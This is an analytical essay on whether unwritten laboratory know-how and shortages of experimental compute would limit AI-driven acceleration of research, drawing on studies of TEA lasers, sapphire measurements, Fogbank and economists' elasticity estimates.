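In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins traced how the technique reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he asked each laboratory he found for the names of others, and identified seven in Britain that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Three further searches, including a questionnaire to every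 British physics department, found no others. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and about 13 new papers citing the original article appeared every three months. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

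The missing knowledge was often mundane. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the upper electrode. The capacitor was heavy and about the size of a car battery, so a builder who had only the diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The lead to the electrode was then too long, and its inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. Collins and Thorne (2026) explain in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that people who had seen a working laser copied its metal frame, which held the capacitor just above the electrode, and did not need to know why this mattered.

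Personal contact could also pass on mistakes. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. It could not manage this, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes it had filed roughly into shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

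Some of the difficulty came from rivalry. Scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that what one publishes is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins later classed much of this knowledge as relational. He had also chosen a new experimental field because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there. It was also possible to succeed without contact, since a British and a French laboratory came within six months of the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

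### Repeating a measurement on sapphire

Physicists at Moscow State University reported around 1980 that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Q measures how slowly an object stops ringing after something strikes it. A crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second takes about 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude if its Q is 400 million. If its Q is 50 million, the most anyone outside Moscow had measured by early 1999, it takes less than five minutes. Sapphire looked like a good material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to repeat the result.

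Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed the group at Glasgow University. In the summer of 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow group then worked for three weeks on a crystal he had left behind and got no higher than about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. They carried on because they had watched him work and trusted him. In June 1999 he came back with a different crystal, and after another week they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford without him.

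In this experiment, the crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any energy that leaks into the thread makes Q look lower than it is. The visitor used fine silk where the Glasgow group had used piano wire, and kept the thread short. He pumped out the air for only half as long in trial runs so he could do more of them. He greased the thread with lard or by drawing it across the bridge of his nose, though some people's skin was too dry for this. He kept making tiny adjustments for days, whereas the Glasgow group would have accepted a result that stayed the same for a morning.

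Most of this is easy to write down once somebody has noticed that it matters. The Moscow group had even recommended pork fat in a book. The amount of grease is the exception, because the physicists judged it by eye and had no words for it. As a simple partial remedy, Collins proposed that researchers report how many attempts an experiment took, so that others would know how long to persist. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the result independently with tungsten wire. So personal contact made the measurement much easier to repeat, but a determined group could manage without it.

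### Which kinds could an AI acquire?

An AI system could learn relational knowledge if people recorded it, or if they let the system watch and ask questions. Like a human visitor, it would have trouble knowing what to ask, but it could ask far more questions without tiring. The main obstacle is that companies and scientists may not want to share what they know.

A machine would have to learn physical skills by practising. Georgescu and Narayanamurti expect that robots will have to train in laboratories much as doctoral students do. This could take years in chemistry and biology, but it hardly affects AI research.

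Collective knowledge is the hardest to write down, and Collins and Thorne base their argument about language models on it. In an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competent-looking paper in which a physics professor argued that the standard type of detector could not work. They chose not to look into it because they had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal's papers cited each other, and the paper's attack on relativity was of a familiar kind. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking in small, closed groups, and that language models have no access to these conversations.

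However, an AI system that can search the literature could check several of these things, such as the author's record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources, but they reply that relying on such statistics would rule out every radical idea at the start, whereas physicists sometimes consider a strange claim because they respect the person making it. They also concede that AI may soon learn from speech, and they can imagine a system joining a community of physicists, though it would first need the broad training physicists get as students.

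Another claim is that language models appear to grow more intelligent because people keep writing down more answers for them to learn from. This may explain some improvements on well-known puzzles, but it does not explain AI's new results in mathematics, because nobody had written those down.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) questions whether the third kind exists. It argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn by interacting, not that a group has knowledge of its own. If so, an AI system that took part in enough conversations might learn what any newcomer learns.

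### Books and craftsmen in the Industrial Revolution

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes propositional knowledge, about why things work, from prescriptive knowledge, about how to do them. Prescriptive knowledge includes both written recipes and unwritten craft skill. Before the eighteenth century, in his account, bursts of invention tended to die out because people who had found a useful technique rarely knew why it worked, so they could not improve it much. From the middle of that century, encyclopedias, learned societies and private letters put people who understood theory in touch with people who made things. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* stresses that knowledge flowed both ways, since problems from the workshop also changed what theorists worked on.

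James Watt's steam engine needed both scientific theory and precise machining. In the 1760s Watt found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil. The chemist Joseph Black explained that turning water into steam takes a great deal of heat, which the steam releases when it condenses. This helped Watt understand why existing engines, which cooled their cylinder at every stroke, wasted so much fuel. But his own design needed a cylinder so accurate that steam could not escape around the piston. He could not get a good enough one until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the mid-1770s, about ten years after Watt had worked out the design.

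Mokyr later tested the importance of skill with Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023). They compared 41 English counties and found that the textile industry grew most between the 1760s and the 1830s in places that had started with low wages and many skilled metalworkers. Literacy did not predict growth. People in every county could get the same books, so this does not show that books were unimportant, but it suggests that when written knowledge is available everywhere, practical skill determines who can use it.

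AI now makes written knowledge much easier to use, so practical experience may become the scarcer of the two. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* gives the example of engineers at Toyota's North American research laboratory, who in 2020 found that solid battery materials were failing in a way existing theory did not predict. Researchers at Vanderbilt University revised the theory, which then helped with battery design. The author doubts that such surprises will often reach theorists, because companies have little reason to share their failures.

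### What a field loses when an expert dies

If experts carry a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, research should suffer when they die. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) by comparing the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who were still alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Because the deaths were unexpected, they probably caused the decline.

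But the decline was larger among co-authors who worked on similar topics, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. If hands-on skill had been the main loss, co-authors who worked near the dead scientist should have suffered most, and they did not. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a follow-up by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, found that after a star's death, papers in the field by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by about 8 percent. An expert's death can therefore reduce collaborators' output while opening the field to others. These results, like the permanent losses that Waldinger found in German universities, show that people are hard to replace, but they do not show that unwritten technique is the reason.

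A clearer case of lost technique is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. According to a 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the agency in charge had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew had since retired or left. Problems in making it again cost nearly $70 million and delayed the refurbishment of a warhead by at least a year. Engineers at Los Alamos later explained that the original material owed its properties to an impurity that a modern cleaning process removed from one of the ingredients. Better records would have helped, but they could not have explained the impurity's role, because the original staff did not know about it.

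### The case that discovery needs tacit knowledge

Georgescu and Narayanamurti apply these ideas to AI. They reject the idea that research consists of scientists reading papers, forming hypotheses, testing them and writing more papers. They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is publications, and one database lists about 170 million of them. Only about 35 percent of those are free to read, and a little under half are either free or from publishers with public deals with AI companies. Below the waterline are laboratory notebooks, manuals and technical reports, which are hard to find. At the bottom is knowledge that exists only in people's memories.

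Much research know-how is knowledge of what didn't work. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so a model trained on the literature learns about the successes but little about the dead ends. Part of this knowledge is lost when a technician retires. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model only on what worked in some field and another on both what worked and what didn't. The difference in their performance would show how much the missing failures matter.

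Their main evidence is that AI systems had read most of the literature without making any ground-breaking discoveries. They allow for an exception in mathematics, which they attribute to mathematics being one of the best-documented disciplines. That explanation is reasonable, but mathematics is also unusual because it needs no experiments and a computer can check its results. Either of these could have contributed more to AI's success there than good documentation did.

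### Three replies

One reply is that much know-how stayed unwritten because writing it down took effort and brought no reward, journals had no room for it, and competitors would have benefited. Even for the TEA laser, a later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the tools, though the first laboratory to follow it still telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. Georgescu and Narayanamurti themselves suggest that AI could help to keep laboratory notebooks and compile guides to common failures. Making know-how easier to record does not remove the commercial reasons for secrecy, but a company can train its own AI on its know-how without publishing it.

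Another reply is that a machine can learn a skill without anyone stating the rules. Polanyi observed that we can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how, and neural networks now learn to do this from examples. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that this changed the argument. Programmers built the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into rules, so the systems missed whatever the experts could not say. Neural networks find their own rules, and in games such as chess they do it by playing millions of games against themselves.

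In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents who received suggestions from an AI system trained on past conversations. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least experienced gained most and the best gained little, as one would expect if the system had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on.

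This kind of learning needs many examples and a way to tell good results from bad. A support centre produces thousands of conversations a day, but the sapphire experiment produced a few results a day at best. A system learning the right amount of grease by trial and error would therefore need a long time or many sets of apparatus.

Know-how is much easier to capture in AI research than in the sapphire experiment, because the work leaves a digital record. Version histories show every change to the code, and logs show how each run behaved, including the runs that failed. A company can save all of this without first deciding what matters, which avoids the problem the makers of Fogbank had. The record still leaves out why a researcher chose one experiment over another, unless they discussed it in writing or with an AI assistant.

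### What remains unwritten in AI research

Some of the know-how in AI companies concerns large training runs. One researcher Owen interviewed spent much of their time dealing with problems in large computing clusters, which research papers seldom mention. Another had worked out undocumented details of AI chip design to write faster code for the chips. Both thought a lack of training data on such work could make it harder to automate. Owen left open whether this was a major obstacle.

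Two reports from Meta suggest that engineers can turn this know-how into software within a few years. *OPT* (2022), by Susan Zhang and colleagues, describes training a language model on 992 chips for about two months. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the model's error jumped, they restarted from an earlier saved copy with smaller adjustments, and they learned which warning signs showed how far back to go. They also published their logbook. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a run on up to 16,384 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Only three needed significant manual intervention, and software handled the rest. The two reports don't count interventions in quite the same way, but the later run used about 16 times as many chips and apparently needed far less attention from people.

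Researchers also need to know which results from small models will hold for large ones. Some of this knowledge is already published, such as Reflection AI's advice to treat differences under 5 percent as noise. Mathematics has also replaced some of it. The best size for each training adjustment normally changes as a model gets wider, so engineers used to rely on experience or expensive trials. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues derived a way to scale a network that keeps the best size roughly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. Choosing which ideas to test depends on research taste, which is harder to express as a formula.

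People in the field seem to worry more about judgement than about craft. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. The practical limits interviewees mentioned most were compute (11 interviews) and data (five). These answers are only weak evidence that unwritten know-how matters less, because the published findings do not treat such know-how as a separate topic, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

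Know-how also moves between companies when staff change jobs. Researchers in three of the interviews doubted that a company could keep an advantage to itself, and Field and colleagues list staff mobility, espionage and independent discovery among the reasons. A company that loses an engineer may struggle for a while, but the field loses little if the engineer joins a competitor. Automated researchers would not spread know-how this way, because they do not change jobs.

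Automation could also reduce what people know. One of Owen's interviewees thought that researchers come to understand a new experiment partly by writing the code themselves, because they notice every decision. OpenAI has reported that its researchers now ask colleagues for less technical help, which saves time but leaves fewer occasions to pass on know-how. If this continues, some knowledge may exist only in AI systems and their logs, and a company would find it harder to go back to relying on human researchers.

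### A delay, a lasting limit or a falling cost?

Suppose that 10 percent of research time goes to work that needs know-how only people have, and that AI does everything else 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/50), or about 8.5, times as fast. The speedup after that depends on how the 10 percent changes.

| If unwritten know-how is | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
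|---|---|---|---|---|
| a delay of two years | 8.5 times as fast | 8.5 | 50 | 50 |
| a lasting limit | 8.5 times as fast | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| a cost that halves every year | 8.5 times as fast | 14.5 | 22.5 | 31 |

A delay would postpone Davidson and Houlden's forecast without changing its shape, because their simulations start once AI can fully replace human researchers. A lasting limit would undermine the forecast more, because research could never go more than ten times as fast, however good the AI became, so acceleration would stop. A burden that shrank over time would allow acceleration but spread it over several years.

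The best argument for a lasting limit is that research keeps producing new know-how. Collins and Thorne point out that this continues even though scientists eventually explain each trick, as they did with the capacitor lead. The amount of unwritten know-how at any time is roughly the rate at which it appears multiplied by how long it stays unwritten. If a field produces ten new tricks a month and each takes a year to reach print, about 120 are always missing from the literature. If research moved ten times as fast, about 1,200 would be missing, unless people also wrote them down faster.

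But this argument assumes that people discover the tricks. Whoever does the work acquires the know-how, so if AI systems run the experiments, they will find the tricks first and can record them at once. The limit would last only if people kept doing some part of the work for another reason, such as a legal requirement or a lack of capable robots.

In AI research, tacit knowledge therefore looks most like an obstacle that shrinks over time. The work is digital, companies own the records, and Meta's two training runs show how quickly software can take over skilled work. There is less evidence that this applies to judgements the logs don't record.

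In laboratory science, a delay is more likely. The Hungarian bulb machine failed for a year, the Glasgow group needed about a year from its first visit to Moscow, and Fogbank delayed its programme by at least a year. One such delay would barely affect a forecast that covers decades. But if AI is to deliver a century of technological progress in a few years, many new techniques will have to build on one another, and ten in a row that each take a year to master would take a decade.

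## Can more thinking make up for a shortage of experiments?

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to develop ideas into something usable ultimately limits growth more than the supply of possible ideas does.

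AI companies have a similarly large number of options. If researchers can include or leave out each of 30 changes to a training recipe, there are more than a billion possible recipes. Automated researchers with all the know-how of human ones could suggest many more changes, but the company could still test only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Developing an idea takes both thought and tests. Weitzman's model combines them into a single cost, so we can't use it to work out which would run short first. A company with many thinkers and few experiments will do well if good researchers can rule out nearly all of the billion recipes by thinking about them. But most of the extra thinking will achieve nothing if researchers have to test a recipe to find out whether it is good.

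### A formula for thinking and testing

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, it reads:

research effort = [w × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*C* is experimental compute and *L* is cognitive labour, each as a multiple of its starting level, and *w* is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The formula does not work when σ is exactly one, but as σ nears one, the result approaches C^w × L^(1−w), the form Davidson and Houlden use.

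Suppose the two inputs have equal weights, and a company gets 100 times as much cognitive labour but no more compute. If σ is 0.7, the exponent on labour is about −0.43, and 100^−0.43 is 0.14. Compute has not changed, so its term is 1. The average of the two terms is 0.57, and raising that to the power of −2.33 gives a 3.7-fold increase in research effort. However much labour the company adds, the labour term stays above zero and the average stays above 0.5, so research effort can rise at most about fivefold. If σ is one, research effort rises by a factor of 10, the square root of 100. If σ is two, it rises by a factor of 30.

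| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | None |

The highest figure is only about 2.4 times the lowest with ten times the labour, but more than 1,000 times the lowest with 10,000 times the labour. The elasticity therefore matters much less for a company whose AI gives its staff moderate help than for one running the equivalent of millions of researchers.

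When σ is below one, extra compute becomes more valuable as labour grows. With σ at 0.7, a company that has already increased its labour 100-fold would get 82 percent more research effort by doubling its compute, but only 8 percent more by doubling its labour.

The ceiling also depends on the weights, which correspond roughly to each input's share of research spending at the start. If compute accounts for two-thirds instead of half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 falls from about 5 to 2.6. Duplicated work (a λ below one) can also make progress rise less than research effort does.

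### One set of companies, two answers

The elasticity also determines whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips once AI does all the research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions:

- **If σ is above one,** progress accelerates as long as the returns to research are above one. A fixed stock of chips adds no further requirement.
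- **If σ is exactly one,** the returns multiplied by the weight on labour have to be above one. With equal weights, the returns themselves have to be above two.
- **If σ is below one,** research effort has a ceiling, so progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as efficiency improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then make accelerating progress too.

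They then estimated σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If it uses 2 percent more compute per researcher for every 1 percent fall in the price of compute relative to wages, σ is 2.

In the first version of the model, research needs labour and compute, and the size of the largest models does not matter. This version gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces compute. In the second version, research needs labour and experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and the estimated σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

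Data from the same companies can lead to opposite answers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose wages stay the same while the price of compute halves, and companies respond by using four times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has doubled twice while its price has halved once, so σ appears to be two.

Now suppose the largest training runs have grown eightfold over the same period, and that a useful experiment has to be 1 percent of their size. Each experiment uses eight times as much compute at half the price per unit, so it costs four times as much. With four times the compute, each researcher can run half as many experiments. The price of an experiment has doubled twice and the number per researcher has halved once, so σ appears to be 0.5. Whitfill and Wu found a similar pattern in the real data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the cost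 of an experiment near the size of the largest models rose faster than wages did.

It is unclear which version is right. The first has better data, but taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first version described research correctly. The first version also ignores that better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. If algorithms in the example had halved that compute, the price of an experiment would have fallen fourfold and the number per researcher would have risen eightfold. That would make σ 1.5, so the first estimate is probably too high.

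The data are also weak. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. They also treat all researchers as equally able, so the estimates can't show whether better thinkers could replace experiments.

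### The case for a bottleneck

Erdil and Barnett's argument that a shortage of compute would stall the acceleration depends on σ being below one. They knew of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrowed one from manufacturing, where Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 limits research effort to about five times its starting level.

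A limit like this caps the speed of progress, and it also prevents a company from staying at its new, faster pace. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement needs more experiments than the last, and a company already making the best possible use of its chips cannot run more. Suppose progress rises in proportion to research effort (λ = 1), and each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given effort produces (β = 1). Even with research effort at its ceiling, growth would be back to its original rate once efficiency had improved fivefold, and it would keep slowing after that. This is one way to arrive at Erdil and Barnett's conclusion that the acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

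Evidence from other parts of the economy is not much more encouraging. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson converts the range of economists' estimates into ceilings on the pace of AI research, from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace, however many automated researchers there are and however clever they become.

### Ways to need less compute

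Davidson doubts that these ceilings apply to AI, partly because researchers can reduce how much compute an experiment needs. They could run smaller experiments, choose better ones, and stop unpromising runs early. If each experiment took a tenth as much compute, a company could run ten times as many, and the ceiling at 0.7 would rise from 5 to 50 times the original research effort.

The long-run benefit of using smaller experiments depends on whether the compute savings keep growing. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth the size of the largest ones, they can do 1,000 tests with the compute of one large run. But if that fraction stays fixed, it raises the level of research effort without changing the conditions for acceleration. To change them, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large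 runs from small ones. There may be limits to how far they can improve, since Epoch AI notes that some algorithmic changes help mainly at large scale.

More efficient code is another route. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that writes and tests programs, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 percent. When a change only makes code faster, researchers can usually check it by timing the code and comparing its outputs, without training a model. But it would take about 70 gains of this size to double the speed of training, and researchers would still not know which new methods would produce a more capable model.

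Better algorithms could ease the shortage itself by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the automated workforce and the number of experiments, research effort doubles too, even if thinking cannot replace experiments at all. Progress would then accelerate whenever the returns to research were above one. This requires that the compute needed to run AI and the compute needed to train it fall at similar rates, and that experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful.

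A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If large experiments had been essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. This is good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of large experiments for each discovery. It is weaker evidence that thinking replaced them, because the numbers of researchers and small experiments were also growing.

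Davidson also suggests that progress needs only one kind of research that does not depend much on compute. Researchers might, for example, improve the software tools around a model or use the model to produce better training data. If one kind of research stalled for lack of compute, they could switch to another. The production function does not allow for this because it includes only one way to do research. But the other kinds of research would have to produce enough progress to replace the one that stalled, and training on new data also takes compute.

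In theory, cognitive labour could replace experiments completely, because an unlimited number of thinkers could do all of a neural network's calculations in their heads and work out the result. Davidson does not suggest that anyone could do this in practice. Automated researchers also run on chips, so doing the calculations this way would take far more computing power than running the experiment.

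### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Davidson also questions the borrowed estimates. Economists usually study cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. In the equal-weights formula, doubling labour raises research effort by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 46 percent if σ is 2. Small errors in the data could hide that difference, yet forecasters use the estimates to predict the effect of thousands of times more labour, a range over which nobody has tested the formula.

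Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher. Charles Jones has suggested that companies at first struggle to use a large supply of new workers, but later find production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks. That may be optimistic, because they would have to test new ways of working, and some of those tests would take compute.

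The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking. A washing machine manufacturer has no obvious way to learn more by running its factory on a tiny scale, whereas AI researchers routinely learn from small-scale experiments.

Davidson also objects that the ceilings look too low. He asks how fast software would improve if a company suddenly had trillions of superintelligent researchers but only today's chips. He finds it implausible that the pace would be less than ten times today's, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than 30 times. He bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thinking. He accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

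Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and one. He says this range makes little difference while cognitive labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, but at 1,000 times his formula gives a 32-fold increase in research effort if σ is one and a 10-fold increase if it is 0.83.

This matters for Davidson and Houlden's forecast, which starts with a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour and assumes that σ is one. Their central estimate is that software progress becomes about eight times as fast, which is consistent with equal weights and a λ of 0.6. Changing only σ gives the following results.

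| Elasticity (σ) | Rise in research effort | Rise in the pace of software progress | Time for six years' software progress at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | 8 times | 9 months |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 4 times | 18 months |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 2.5 times | About 2.5 years |

Even the lowest of these would be a large acceleration. But the initial jump accounts for most of the speed in Davidson and Houlden's central case, so moving from one end of Davidson's preferred range to the other halves that speed.

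In the same essay, Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without any new hardware. The estimate allowed for compute bottlenecks, and he described the numbers as very tentative.

### Settling it by experiment

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that researchers have already got most of what they can from existing data. One of their calculations uses OpenAI's growth after 2022, when its spending on compute rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They assume that the efficiency of training language models tripled each year, and they attribute two-thirds of research effort to compute because that is roughly its share of research spending. These figures put the returns to research just below one.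 If chips are fixed and σ is one, only the remaining third of research effort responds to more researchers, so the returns fall to about 0.3 and progress fades.

That result depends heavily on the assumed elasticity, which the calculation does not test. The calculation also attributes all the progress to OpenAI's own staff and chips, even though the company benefits from ideas published elsewhere. Counting outside researchers would probably raise the estimate, because academic staff and computing power have grown more slowly than OpenAI's.

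Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random assignment matters because companies normally give more compute to the people and projects they expect to succeed. Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data.

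Suppose the first experiment gives one group of researchers a hundredth of the usual compute. If compute and labour have equal weights in the production function, the group's research effort should fall to about 4 percent of its usual level when σ is 0.7, 10 percent when σ is one, and 30 percent when σ is two. These differences are much easier to detect than the ones that would result from doubling a workforce. Companies could also run the opposite experiment and give one team 100 times as many AI agents as another, which was never practical with human staff.

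The experiment would still be hard to run well. Large discoveries are rare, so a comparison would need many groups or a long trial. Groups in the same company copy each other's ideas. Researchers might also take months to learn how to work with little compute, in which case a short trial would understate how well thinking can replace experiments. Ho and Whitfill add that testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. They do not expect experiments to settle the whole debate.

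### What companies spend on experiments

Company spending shows that AI developers now rely heavily on exploratory work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running its models for users. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research. Nobody outside the company knows how much went to experiments.

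Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 12.3 percent of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. A company that follows the leaders can copy what they have learned, so it should need fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

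These are estimates of spending, not of calculations performed. Chips often stand idle between experiments or while researchers fix bugs, so exploratory work's share of computation is probably lower than its share of spending. The OpenAI figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year.

OpenAI would presumably not have spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar on final training runs if its researchers could have worked out the right design more cheaply by thinking. But that spending only reflects what was worth buying when thinking was expensive. A company might spend just as much on compute with σ at 0.7 as at 2, and the difference would appear only when the price of thinking changed.

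The estimates also raise a problem for Whitfill and Wu's study. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of the compute in training runs, but Denain and Wu's figures suggest that spending on everything other than final runs was about nine times the spending on final runs. This would not affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed the same from 2014 to 2024, but nobody has published the figures needed to check that.

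### OpenAI's agents and experiments in 2026

More recent evidence comes from OpenAI, where cognitive labour has grown quickly. The company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

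In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Researchers also asked for less technical help. They posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels. Attendance fell at several teams' regular sessions for troubleshooting experiments, and one of those teams stopped holding them.

These changes suggest that a labour shortage had been limiting how many experiments researchers ran. If compute had been the only limit, easier coding and troubleshooting would not have let them run more. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly, so some or all of the increase may have come from new chips. It calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

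An agent-workday also differs from a day of a person's work, because eight hours that an agent spends on a bad approach still count as a full agent-workday. Agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they did very little high-level planning. In a follow-up report in November, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help but failed 75 percent of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs trained models. This weakness matters for Davidson's argument because better inference code is one way a company could free up compute for experiments.

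In August, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure computing environments after signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute researchers used for one type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but they shifted compute to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers could evidently replace experiments on one model with experiments on another. A cut in total compute could have let us measure the elasticity, but the total hardly changed, so we can't tell from this episode whether researchers could have replaced experiments with thinking.

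### Why none of this measures the elasticity

The main difficulty in estimating σ is that labour and compute have grown together. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Suppose an agent-workday were worth a human workday, so that cognitive labour had grown 4.1-fold, and experimental compute had tripled along with the budget. With equal weights, research effort would have grown 3.5-fold whether σ were 0.7, one or two. When both inputs grow by similar amounts, neither has to replace the other, so we could learn almost nothing about σ even from perfect data on progress.

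The evidence from Anthropic has the same problem. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the company's research from accelerating further over the next year. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. Finding no bottleneck while compute is growing this fast is little evidence about what would happen if that growth stopped.

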